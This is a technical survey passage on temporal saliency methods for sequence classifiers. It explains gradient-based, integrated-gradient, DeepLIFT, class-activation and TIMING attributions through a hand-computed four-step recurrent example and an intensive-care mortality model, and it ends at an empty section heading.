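# Temporal saliency methods for sequence classifiers

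## Sequence classifiers and the question a saliency map answers

A temporal saliency method takes a trained classifier and one input sequence and scores each time step by how much the model's prediction relied on it. The sequence can be any set of measurements in time order, such as a patient's heart rate or a machine's vibration, and the classifier is usually a neural network with too many weights to follow by hand. People use the scores to check a model before they trust it, to find faults in its training data, or to learn about the disease or the machine itself. *Sequential Interpretability* (Shickel and Rashidi, 2020) calls this family of techniques sequential saliency. *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification* (Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues, 2022) classifies them as explanations based on time points, as opposed to those based on a characteristic subsequence or a similar example.

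Intensive care is the standard example. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) describes a mortality model built from 22,988 admissions in MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. The network receives eight vital signs and twenty laboratory values in hourly blocks over 48 hours, along with fixed facts such as age. After every hour, it outputs a new probability that the patient will die within the next 48 hours. Suppose the last probability is 0.9. Which hours did the model rely on? It might have relied on a fall in blood pressure at hour 45, or on a laboratory result from the first night.

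The data complicate the answer even before anyone applies a saliency method. Tonekaboni and colleagues filled the gaps between laboratory results by repeating the last value until a new one arrived. A lactate level from hour 6 therefore also appears in the input at hours 7, 8 and 9, and the network may have responded to any of the copies.

### Notation

The input is a grid $X$ with $D$ rows and $T$ columns. The entry $x_{d,t}$ is the value of feature $d$ (one of the measured variables) at time step $t$, and $x_t$ is the whole column at that step. The classifier computes a score $S_c(X)$ for each class $c$. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) defines a saliency method as a rule that takes the classifier, the input and a target class and returns a second grid $R(X)$ of the same shape. This grid is the saliency map, and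 its entry $R_{d,t}$ is the attribution of the input value $x_{d,t}$. Some methods give signed attributions, which show whether the value raised or lowered the class score, and others give only a size.

The definition specifies the shape of the map but not what its numbers mean. Interpreting them is easier if we know how an early measurement can affect the output, which differs between the two main kinds of sequence network.

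### How an LSTM carries information

A recurrent network processes the sequence one step at a time, updating a vector called the hidden state, $h_t$. Information from hour 3 must pass through 45 more updates to affect a prediction made after hour 48. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and three gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other vectors entry by entry. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) give the full equations in *LSTM*. Without the optional "peephole" connections, the network computes one step as follows.

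The network first computes a candidate update from the new input and the previous hidden state:

$$z_t = \tanh(W_z x_t + R_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$

From the same two vectors, but with separate weights for each, it computes the input gate $i_t$, the forget gate $f_t$ and the output gate $o_t$, using the sigmoid function to keep every entry between 0 and 1. Then it updates the cell and the hidden state:

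$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The input gate sets how much of the candidate enters the cell. The forget gate sets how much of the old content stays; the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this as a choice between keeping the memory and flushing it. The output gate sets how much of the cell appears in the hidden state. After the last step, a final layer turns $h_T$ into the class scores. Greff and colleagues compared this design with eight variants, each with one change, across 5,400 training runs and found that the forget gate and the output activation function were the most critical parts.

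Starting from an empty cell and substituting each update into the next gives

$$c_T = \sum_{s=1}^{T} (f_T \odot f_{T-1} \odot \cdots \odot f_{s+1}) \odot i_s \odot z_s$$

So the fraction of step $s$'s contribution that remains in the cell is the product of all later forget gates. If a forget gate stays at 0.9, about 0.7% of the contribution from hour 1 remains at hour 48, compared with 62% if it stays at 0.99.

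That product would be a poor saliency score because the gates themselves depend on the inputs. A reading at hour 20 can drive the forget gate to zero and clear the cell, which may change the prediction completely even though the sum contains no contribution from hour 20. The mortality model of Tonekaboni and colleagues has the same problem. It uses gated recurrent units, a simplified relative of the LSTM in which a single update gate replaces the input and forget gates.

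### How a temporal convolutional network carries information

A temporal convolutional network has no running state. It is a stack of layers, each as long as the input, and each position in a layer is a weighted sum of a few positions in the layer below, followed by a nonlinear function. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, describe a generic version. Its convolutions are causal, meaning that the value at time $s$ uses only time $s$ and earlier. They are also dilated, meaning that the inputs to the sum lie a fixed distance $\delta$ apart. With a kernel of $k$ weights $w(0), \dots, w(k-1)$, the sum is

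$$F(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} w(i)\, x_{s - \delta i}$$

One such layer reaches $(k-1)\delta$ steps into the past. Stacked layers add their reaches, so the receptive field, the stretch of input that can affect one output, is one step plus the sum of these terms. For a kernel of 3 and four layers with dilations 1, 2, 4 and 8,

$$1 + 2 \times (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 31 \text{ steps}$$

The same sum with a kernel of 2 gives 16, the figure in *Probabilistic Forecasting with Temporal Convolutional Neural Network* (2019). The layers need careful counting, though. Bai and colleagues put two convolutions with the same dilation in each block, so four of their blocks with a kernel of 3 would cover 61 steps.

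This arithmetic can be used to check a saliency map. If a convolutional network with a 31-step receptive field makes its prediction from the last position after 48 hours, hours 1 to 17 cannot affect the output, so any map that gives them a nonzero score is wrong. This check does not work for an LSTM, because every hour has some path to the end. Even in the convolutional network, an hour inside the receptive field may have little effect on the output, because the weights on its path may be close to zero. The two designs also differ in path length. Early and late hours both pass through four layers of the convolutional network, whereas in the LSTM the path is longer for earlier hours. This causes vanishing saliency, the shrinking of gradient scores for early steps.

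### Three questions behind one map

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) observe in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that researchers have no agreed definition of "attribution". In practice, readers take the same saliency map as the answer to any of three questions.

A saliency map can address three different questions. The first is where the data carry information about the class. In the hospital case, this means the hours at which patients who die differ from patients who survive, and the answer does not depend on any trained network. The second is where the model is sensitive, meaning the steps at which a small change to the input would change the output. The third is which inputs produced this output, compared with a baseline, a reference value (often zero or the mean) that stands for an absent input. Answers to the third question are often required to satisfy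 completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) uses the example of a car detector to distinguish sensitivity from contribution. Sensitivity scores show what would make a picture more or less like a car, but not what makes it a car.

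All three can disagree in a model with two weights. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, construct data from a target $y$ and an unrelated disturbance $\varepsilon$. Treating their two coordinates as time steps gives $x_1 = y + \varepsilon$ and $x_2 = \varepsilon$, so the linear model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $y$ exactly. With $y = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 3$, the input is (4, 3) and the output is 1.

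| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Information about $y$ in this step alone | some | none |
| Change in output per unit change in input | +1 | −1 |
| Contribution compared with baseline (0, 0) | +4 | −3 |
| Contribution compared with baseline (3, 3) | +1 | 0 |

The model is equally sensitive to both steps, although only one of them carries any information by itself. The two sets of contributions differ even though both satisfy completeness. Kindermans and colleagues treat the choice of baseline as an estimate of the disturbance. With the right estimate, (3, 3) in this example, the contributions fall on the informative step, but finding that estimate requires data as well as the model's weights.

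Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call a variable like step 2 a suppressor. A suppressor has no statistical association with the target but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another variable. Their medical example is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model needs the patient's age to interpret the reading. Similarly, a model could need a patient's ordinary blood pressure from the first hours of a hospital stay to interpret a drop at hour 40.

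Whether the model "uses" a suppressor depends on how the inputs change. Changing $x_2$ alone changes the output, but across real cases $\varepsilon$ shifts both steps together and the output does not vary with it. Haufe and colleagues take a case of this kind as a reason to doubt the phrase "using a feature" altogether. They also argue that methods that assign importance to suppressors cannot do most of what people want from them, such as checking a model against a doctor's knowledge, because the doctor will see an irrelevant variable highlighted and may reject a sound model.

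Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right method depends on the purpose. They compared two versions of Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a model's output among its inputs. One version breaks the correlations between inputs and the other respects them. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four features of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. The version that respects correlations still gave body mass index a share of the output because it varies along with features the model does use, which is plainly wrong as a description of the model. But the same version recovered more of the true genes in a search for those that drive a simulated drug response. The version that breaks correlations was the better guide for loan applicants who wanted to lower the risk that a bank's model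 assigned to them.

Chen and colleagues seem right that no single answer serves every purpose, and Haufe and colleagues are right that readers switch between answers without noticing. Saliency maps are usually judged by faithfulness, which means agreement with what the model uses. By that standard, a map should mark step 2 if the comparison is with zero. The error is in then presenting step 2 as a symptom.

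Conversely, as Ismail and colleagues point out, one can know in advance which inputs are informative without knowing that the model uses all of them. If twenty consecutive hours all show the same sign of decline, a classifier can reach full accuracy using only one of them.

### When the model predicts at every step

The model discussed so far produces one output at the end of the sequence, but many clinical models produce one at each step. *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) defines both kinds of task on MIMIC-III. In its in-hospital mortality task, the model makes a single prediction from the first 48 hours of a stay. In its decompensation task, the model predicts every hour whether the patient will die within the next 24 hours. *Multi-Modal Contrastive Learning for Online Clinical Time-Series Applications*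 (2024) also uses the in-hospital mortality task.

When a classifier makes a prediction at every step, an importance score has to specify two times. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) defines the score as the importance of an observation at time $a$ for the prediction at time $b$, where $b$ is the same step or a later one. Over 48 hourly steps, that gives 1,176 scores for each feature instead of 48, and showing them in a single grid requires choosing how to combine them. Leung and colleagues average over a window of later predictions. Tonekaboni and colleagues count only the effect on the prediction at the same step, so their scores omit any effect a measurement has on the prediction three hours later.

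Another choice is whether to explain the level of the output or its change. In one of Tonekaboni and colleagues' artificial data sets, the correct label switches from 0 to 1 at the first spike in a particular feature and then stays at 1. If the spike comes at step 20, an accurate model's output of 1 at step 60 still depends on that spike, but nothing at step 60 has changed the output. The step that matters for the prediction at step 60 is therefore step 20 if we are explaining the level, while no step matters if we are explaining the change.

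### The four-step example

Differences between methods are easiest to follow on a model that one can compute by hand. The four-step example is a recurrent model with one feature, no gates and a hidden state that is a single number:

$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad h_0 = 0$$

The input is $x = (4, 0, 1, 1)$. The hidden state is 4 after the first step and 2 after each of the others, so $h_4 = 2$.

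The model has two readouts. The linear score is $h_4$, which equals 2. The capped score is $\min(h_4, 1)$, which equals 1, and it represents a classifier that is already certain, so more evidence no longer raises its output. The input has a large value far from the end, two small values near the end, and a zero, which is also the most common baseline value. Sensitivity and contribution are both well defined in this example, but the question of where the data carry information has no answer because there are no training data or classes.

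### Two tests and a measure

People can see whether a saliency map of a photograph highlights the car, but they can't check a map of laboratory values by eye. Researchers therefore rely on two indirect tests.

The deletion test removes the inputs with the highest scores and measures how much the model's output or accuracy changes. If the map is faithful, the change should be large. Tonekaboni and colleagues ran it on the mortality model in two ways, removing either every observation with a score above the 95th percentile or the top 50 observations for each patient. Every cell of the network's input must contain a number, so removing an observation means replacing its value. They carried the previous measurement forward, because the neighbouring hours would otherwise reveal most of the deleted value. The replacement can create an off-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training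 data, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone.

In the planted-signal test, researchers build artificial data with a signal at known positions, train a model on it and compare the saliency map with those positions. Ismail and colleagues filled grids of 50 features by 50 time steps with noise, then added a constant to a chosen block of cells for one class and subtracted it for the other. The spike data of Tonekaboni and colleagues have three features and 80 time steps, and the correct answer is a single cell, the first spike in the feature that sets the label. The test assumes that the model learned the planted rule, but *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that even perfect accuracy does not guarantee this.

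The usual measure of success on planted signals is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The calculation starts by ranking all cells from highest to lowest score. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of cells so far that belong to the planted signal, and recall is the share of the planted signal found so far. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, and is 1 when every planted cell ranks above every other cell. For example, if a map ranks four cells in the order planted, empty, planted, empty, precision is 1 at the first planted cell and 2/3 at the second, so AUPRC is about 0.83.

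A map of random scores gets an AUPRC close to the share of planted cells, which is under half a percent in the spike data. An AUPRC of 0.3 would be well above chance there, but no better than chance in a grid that is one-third signal. Ismail and colleagues also weight precision and recall by the size of the saliency scores, so their figures are not directly comparable with plain AUPRC from other work.

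## Gradient methods

The simplest saliency map of a neural network is the derivative of its output with respect to each input value. The software that trains the network already computes derivatives with respect to the weights, and it can compute the input derivatives just as easily. Later methods also use derivatives, but they evaluate them at other points, multiply them by another quantity, or take them with respect to the output of the last convolutional layer instead of the input.

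### The raw gradient and gradient times input

The raw gradient scores each input value by its partial derivative:

$$R_{d,t} = \frac{\partial S_c(X)}{\partial x_{d,t}}$$

To compute a gradient saliency map, one runs the sequence through the network, chooses a class and backpropagates from that class's score to the input. One forward and one backward pass yield the whole map. Shickel and Rashidi explain it as a first-order Taylor expansion, in which the network behaves near the input like a linear model $w^\top X + b$ whose weights $w$ are the gradient.

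In the four-step example, substituting each hidden state into the next gives

$$h_4 = 0.125\,x_1 + 0.25\,x_2 + 0.5\,x_3 + x_4$$

so the gradients of the linear score are (0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1). A small change to the last reading moves the score eight times as far as the same change to the first. The input (4, 0, 1, 1) plays no part in these numbers, and any other four readings would get the same map.

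Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the reading, which gives attributions of (0.5, 0, 0.5, 1). These add up to the output of 2. The first step has the smallest gradient but ties with the third because its reading is four times as large. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that the product implicitly compares the input with a baseline of zero. Step 2 has a reading of zero, so its attribution is zero, although the score is twice as sensitive to it as to step 1. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) describe the same effect for images in *SmoothGrad*. If black is coded as zero, a map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

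Gradient times input accounts exactly for the output only when the function is linear with no constant term. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a unit that outputs zero for inputs up to 10 and the input minus 10 above that. Just above the threshold, the output is almost zero, but gradient times input assigns slightly more than 10 to the input and −10 to the constant term. A reading's attribution would therefore jump from zero to a large value when the reading barely crossed such a threshold.

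### Saturation and SmoothGrad

With the capped score, $\min(h_4, 1)$, the gradient and gradient times input are both zero at every step. The hidden state is 2, well above the cap, so a small change to any reading doesn't change the output. This is called saturation, which occurs when an input has a large effect over its whole range but none near its current value. The zeros correctly describe the score's sensitivity to small changes, but they don't show which readings brought the score to 1.

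*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the same capped function to show that gradients violate a condition called sensitivity. Sensitivity requires that if an input and a baseline differ in only one value and produce different outputs, that value gets a nonzero attribution. Removing readings one at a time doesn't reveal their contributions either, because setting any single reading in (4, 0, 1, 1) to zero leaves $h_4$ at 1 or more and the capped score at 1.

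Real sequence classifiers saturate in several places. The sigmoid and tanh functions inside an LSTM flatten at both ends, as does the function that converts the final class score into a probability. For a sigmoid output $p$, the derivative is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 when the model gives a patient a 0.9 chance of dying and about 0.001 at 0.999. The same evidence would get a saliency map about ninety times fainter at 0.999. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore prefer to explain the score before the final sigmoid or softmax, which avoids saturation at the output but not inside the network. With softmax, they also subtract the average contribution across classes, because adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

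SmoothGrad addresses a different fault. Smilkov and colleagues shifted a picture by an amount too small to see and found that the partial derivatives for a single pixel swung sharply, even though the network classified every intermediate picture correctly. They concluded that a local average would be more meaningful than the gradient at one point:

$$R(X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial X}\Big(X + \varepsilon_j\Big), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

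"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range between the largest and smallest input values, and reports little change beyond 50 noisy copies. The maps were judged by eye, partly on a random sample of 200 images, because there was no ground truth.

SmoothGrad sometimes recovers a nonempty map for the capped score. The readings range from 0 to 4, so the recommended $\sigma$ is between 0.4 and 0.8. The noise pulls $h_4$ below the cap in about 1.5% of copies at $\sigma = 0.4$ and about 14% at $\sigma = 0.8$. The average map is (0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1) multiplied by that fraction. With 50 copies at $\sigma = 0.4$, there is a 47% chance that $h_4$ never falls below the cap, which leaves the map empty.

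### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up gradients along the whole way from a baseline $X'$ to the input:

$$R_{d,t} = (x_{d,t} - x'_{d,t}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(X' + \alpha (X - X')\big)}{\partial x_{d,t}}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ moves the whole series along a straight line from baseline to input. With a zero baseline, the four-step series at $\alpha$ is $(4\alpha, 0, \alpha, \alpha)$ and its hidden state is $2\alpha$. The capped score matches the linear one up to $\alpha = 0.5$, and after that its gradient is zero. The average gradient along the path is thus half of (0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1). Multiplying it by the readings gives (0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5), which adds up to the output of 1.

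The attributions have this sum because, as $\alpha$ increases, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum over all inputs of $(x_{d,t} - x'_{d,t})$ times the gradient. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives $S_c(X) - S_c(X')$, which is completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes completeness as valuable because it gives meaning to the size and sign of each attribution. For example, an attribution of 0.25 is a quarter of a unit of output.

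Completeness also provides a check on the arithmetic. In practice, one replaces the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced points. If the example uses five points, $\alpha$ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, only two lie below the cap, so the attributions sum to 0.8 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system because the system was highly nonlinear.

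Many other maps also satisfy completeness. For example, one could restore the readings one at a time, instead of scaling them all up together, and credit each with the change it causes. In time order, the capped score reaches 0.5 after the first reading and 1 after the third, so the fourth gets no credit. In reverse order, the fourth reading alone raises the score to 1.

| Score and method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
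|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, raw gradient | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | – |
| Linear, gradient times input | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Capped, raw gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Capped, gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capped, integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Capped, restored in time order | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Capped, restored in reverse order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

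Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight-line path with a symmetry condition. Two input features that are interchangeable in the function and have equal values in both the input and the baseline should get equal attributions. Among single paths, only the straight line guarantees this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects that such uniqueness proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. The condition also has less force for sequences, because two time steps in a recurrent model are rarely interchangeable.

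Dumpis and Virtanen (2026), in *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier*, tested how well the method locates sounds in time. They trained a classifier on ten kinds of household sound without labels for when each sound occurred, then compared the attributions with the known times. The highest score fell inside a correct event 82.6% of the time, but the overlap between highlighted and true intervals was only 0.39 of their combined length. The peaks are therefore much more reliable than the edges of the highlighted intervals. Some of the mismatch may accurately reflect what the classifier used, because it can recognise a sound from part of it.

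### What a zero baseline means

With a baseline of (1, 1, 1, 1), the linear score is 1.875 at the baseline and the attributions become (0.375, −0.25, 0, 0). The last two readings get zero attribution because they match the baseline, while the zero at step 2 now lowers the score relative to the baseline. The capped score is 1 at both the baseline and the input, so integrated gradients returns zero at every step. These attributions satisfy completeness because they sum to the difference between the two capped scores, which is zero.

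Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline that contains no signal and has a score near zero, such as a black image. Time series rarely have such a baseline. In raw clinical units, for example, a heart rate of zero is informative. Most classifiers, however, receive standardised data (each value minus a mean, divided by a standard deviation), so zero represents the average.

The average that a zero baseline represents depends on how the data are standardised. *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and Oates, 2016) uses the mean and standard deviation of the training set, so a zero baseline is a flat line at the training mean. *Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations* (Bohne, Windler and Atzmueller, 2025) standardises each series by its own mean and standard deviation, so the flat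 line is at that series' mean.

In either case, a reading exactly at the average gets an attribution of zero, however much the model relies on it. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is high until hour 45, when it drops to the training average. A model could treat that drop as the main warning sign, but with a zero baseline, the hour 45 blood pressure reading gets no attribution, which goes instead to the earlier high readings or to other features. A flat baseline also isn't necessarily neutral. If the model gives the average patient a 0.1 chance of dying, the attributions for a patient at 0.9 sum to 0.8 and explain only the excess over average risk.

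A more realistic baseline can be misaligned in time with the input, a problem that *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) raises for heart recordings. If the baseline is itself a heartbeat, a small shift between it and the input beat creates large differences $x_{d,t} - x'_{d,t}$ around every peak.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, compares the input with a baseline in a single backward pass. It first runs both through the network and records how much each unit's activation differs between them. It then passes back multipliers in place of derivatives. The multiplier from a unit $x$ to a unit $y$ is the contribution of $x$ to the difference in $y$, divided by the difference in $x$. Multipliers combine across layers as derivatives do, by multiplying along each path and adding over paths:

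$$m_{x \to z} = \sum_j m_{x \to y_j}\, m_{y_j \to z}$$

For a weighted sum, the Linear rule sets the multiplier equal to the weight. For a function of one input, such as tanh, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to $\Delta y / \Delta x$. In the capped example, $h_4$ rises from 0 to 2 while the score rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 0.5, whereas the gradient is 0. Passing the multiplier back through the weights gives (0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5), the same result as integrated gradients.

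The two methods can disagree in deeper networks. Sundararajan and colleagues present two networks that compute the same function but get different DeepLIFT attributions. DeepLIFT therefore violates implementation invariance, the requirement that attributions depend only on the function and not on how the network computes it. Gradients and their integrals meet this requirement.

DeepLIFT also has a variant, RevealCancel, for cases where one input matters only if another is present. If a score is the smaller of two inputs, the Rescale rule and integrated gradients both give all the credit to the smaller one. RevealCancel separates positive from negative changes and averages each one's effect when added first and when added second. This splits the credit equally between the two inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues tested these methods on artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters with two planted patterns.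 For the class that required both patterns, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes missed one of them. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer fixed this. On handwritten digits, integrated gradients performed about as well as gradient times input, so saturation isn't a serious problem in every network.

Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to apply DeepLIFT to recurrent networks. An LSTM multiplies a gate by a cell value, and neither the Linear nor the Rescale rule covers a product of two changing quantities.

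### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Convolutional classifiers allow a shortcut, because their last layer still has a time axis. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced the class activation map for pictures, and Wang and colleagues adapted it to time series. Their network ends in global average pooling, which replaces each feature map, the output of one filter at every position, with its average over time. If $A_k(s)$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $s$, $L$ is the number of positions and $w_k^c$ is the final weight for class $c$, then, apart from any constant term,

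$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\, \frac{1}{L}\sum_{s=1}^{L} A_k(s) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{s=1}^{L} \underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c A_k(s)}_{M_c(s)}$$

The class activation map $M_c(s)$ is the weighted sum of the last-layer feature maps at position $s$. Its average over positions is the class score, which follows from swapping the order of the sums. In one artificial data set, Wang and colleagues found that the map marked a sharp drop for one class and a long plateau for another. *dCAM* (2022) notes that the map has only one score per position, because each filter has already mixed the input features. The map therefore cannot separate the contribution of lactate from that of blood pressure, for example.

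Grad-CAM removes the need for global average pooling. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, obtain the weights from gradients at the last convolutional layer, averaged over positions:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{s} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(s)}, \qquad R_c(s) = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k(s)\Big)$$

In a network with global average pooling, each of these gradients equals $w_k^c / L$, so Grad-CAM gives the class activation map up to scale, without its negative values. In other networks, the averaging can hide an effect that changes over time. Suppose a feature map has the value 2 at both an early and a late position, with a gradient of +1 at the first and −1 at the second. The average gradient is zero, so the feature map contributes nothing to the Grad-CAM result. *Learnable Dynamic Temporal Pooling for Time Series Classification* (2021) avoids this by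 multiplying gradient and activation at each position, which would give +2 and −2.

### How the highlights blur

Class activation maps and Grad-CAM score positions in the last layer rather than input time steps. Wang and colleagues use kernels of 8, 5 and 3 without skipping any positions, so each last-layer value depends on $1 + 7 + 4 + 2 = 14$ input steps. A one-step spike can therefore affect the scores of up to 14 positions, and the highest-scoring position may be several steps from the spike. If the network pads its layers to keep the original length, the result looks like a score for each time step, even though neighbouring scores share most of their input.

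Many networks also downsample. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps every second position, so every later kernel reaches twice as far in the original series. *Interpretable AI for Time-Series* (2025) states that each layer widens the receptive field by its kernel size minus one, multiplied by the product of all earlier strides. Three layers with kernels of 3 and strides of 2 therefore have a receptive field of $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15$ steps. The last layer has one position for every eight steps, so a 48-hour stay with hourly steps gets six scores. The network in that paper has a receptive field of about 200 steps at the layer to which Grad-CAM applies.

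Software then stretches the map back to the input length, usually by interpolation, and the smooth curve appears to contain more detail than the six numbers it came from. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) uses the cell size to set an upper limit on precision. If a two-hour event lies within an eight-hour cell and the map highlights the whole cell, at most a quarter of the highlighted hours are correct.

Interpolation also does not account for which inputs fed each position. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) spreads each score over its receptive field in a bell shape, because inputs near the centre usually have more influence. This may be too simple for deep networks. In face recognition networks, *FAME* (2026) found that positions at the top of the last layer drew on the centre of the picture instead of the matching area. Using an earlier layer gives a finer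 grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the resulting maps were much worse at distinguishing classes.

### TIMING

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) makes two criticisms of using integrated gradients with a zero baseline on time series. The first is that the method scales the whole series at once, which preserves the temporal relations between readings. On the path $(4\alpha, 0, \alpha, \alpha)$, for example, the first reading is always four times the last. The gradients therefore never measure how the model responds to a reading when its relation to earlier and later readings is broken.

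Their other complaint is that the intermediate points are off-distribution, so gradients there may be uninformative. The points are certainly off-distribution if each series has been standardised by its own standard deviation, as in Bohne and colleagues' work, because every training series then has a standard deviation of 1, while a series scaled by $\alpha$ has a standard deviation of $\alpha$. The complaint is weaker for data standardised across patients, where a half-scaled series might resemble one from a patient with a milder illness.

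TIMING leaves part of the series at its real values while the rest moves. A mask $M$ has the shape of the input, with 1 for each entry that moves from zero to its real value and 0 for each entry that stays fixed. The path and the attribution for one mask are

$$Z(\alpha; M) = \alpha\,(M \odot X) + (1 - M) \odot X$$

$$\text{MaskingIG}_{d,t}(X, M) = x_{d,t}\, M_{d,t} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(Z(\alpha; M)\big)}{\partial x_{d,t}}\, d\alpha$$

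Jang and colleagues take $S_c$ to be the probability of the predicted class. The final attribution is the average over random masks, counting only those in which the entry moves:

$$\text{TIMING}_{d,t}(X) = \mathbb{E}_M\big[\text{MaskingIG}_{d,t}(X, M) \,\big|\, M_{d,t} = 1\big]$$

A simpler version, RandIG, selects independently for each entry whether to move it. TIMING instead keeps whole segments, each a run of consecutive steps in one feature, so the model still receives stretches of real signal. The default is 50 segments of 10 to 48 steps, and segments may overlap.

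In the capped example, suppose each mask retains one reading, chosen at random. If it retains the fourth, the score is already 1 and the other readings get zero attribution. If it retains the first or the third, the hidden state starts at 0.5 and reaches the cap a third of the way along the path. If it retains the second, the path is the same as without a mask. Averaging the attributions gives about (0.14, 0, 0.14, 0.39), which sums to 0.67 instead of 1.

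Running integrated gradients separately for many masks would be slow. Jang and colleagues prove that, if the gradients are bounded, one can take the average over masks inside the integral:

$$\text{TIMING}_{d,t}(X) = x_{d,t} \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_M\left[\frac{\partial S_c\big(Z(\alpha; M)\big)}{\partial x_{d,t}} \,\middle|\, M_{d,t} = 1\right] d\alpha$$

One new mask at each point on the path is therefore enough. The series changes abruptly as $\alpha$ increases, but the number of gradient evaluations is the same as for ordinary integrated gradients. On the hospital mortality task, TIMING took about 0.04 seconds per patient.

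The published procedure for drawing segments covers some hours more often than others. Each segment must fit inside the stay, so few reach its ends. With the default settings, 48 hours and 32 features, a reading in the middle of the stay remains fixed at about 73% of the points on the path, compared with about 16% for one in the first or last hour. The method corrects for this by averaging only over points where the reading changes, but attributions for the middle hours then average fewer gradients, which makes them noisier for the same amount of computation.

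TIMING satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only gradients of the function. It also satisfies sensitivity when the input and baseline differ in a single entry, which with a zero baseline covers only series that are zero everywhere except one cell. Ordinary integrated gradients covers the other cases through completeness, which TIMING lacks, as the sum of 0.67 shows. Jang and colleagues regard this as the trade-off for comparing the input with many baselines at once. TIMING still multiplies by $x_{d,t}$, so average readings in standardised data receive zero attribution.

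Each component brings a modest gain on the mortality data. Jang and colleagues used their own score, which adds up the changes in output as they remove the highest-ranked readings one by one. When they replaced removed readings with zeros, integrated gradients scored 0.342, the best RandIG 0.354 and TIMING 0.366, with standard errors of about 0.02. Shorter segments, of at most 10 steps, brought little improvement over RandIG. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) objects more broadly that methods adapted to time series still give each reading one number, which cannot express how a value at one time affected the model's use of a value at another.

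### Temporal Integrated Gradients

In *Time Interpret*, Enguehard (2023) adapts integrated gradients to per-step predictions. To score step $t$, Temporal Integrated Gradients removes all later steps, keeps earlier steps at their real values and moves only $x_t$ from its baseline to its real value. Completeness still holds within each step, so the attributions of all features at $t$ add up to the change in output from replacing the baseline with $x_t$. Enguehard then sums the attributions over features and normalises them.

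Before normalisation, the linear score in the four-step example gives (4, 0, 1, 1), because the newest reading always has a weight of 1. The capped score gives (1, 0, 0, 0), because at steps 2, 3 and 4 the earlier readings already bring the hidden state to at least 1, so the newest reading cannot raise the score. Each number describes the prediction at a different step. The 4 is the first reading's effect at step 1, but that reading contributes only 0.5 to the linear score at step 4.

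## Saliency that favours the latest time steps

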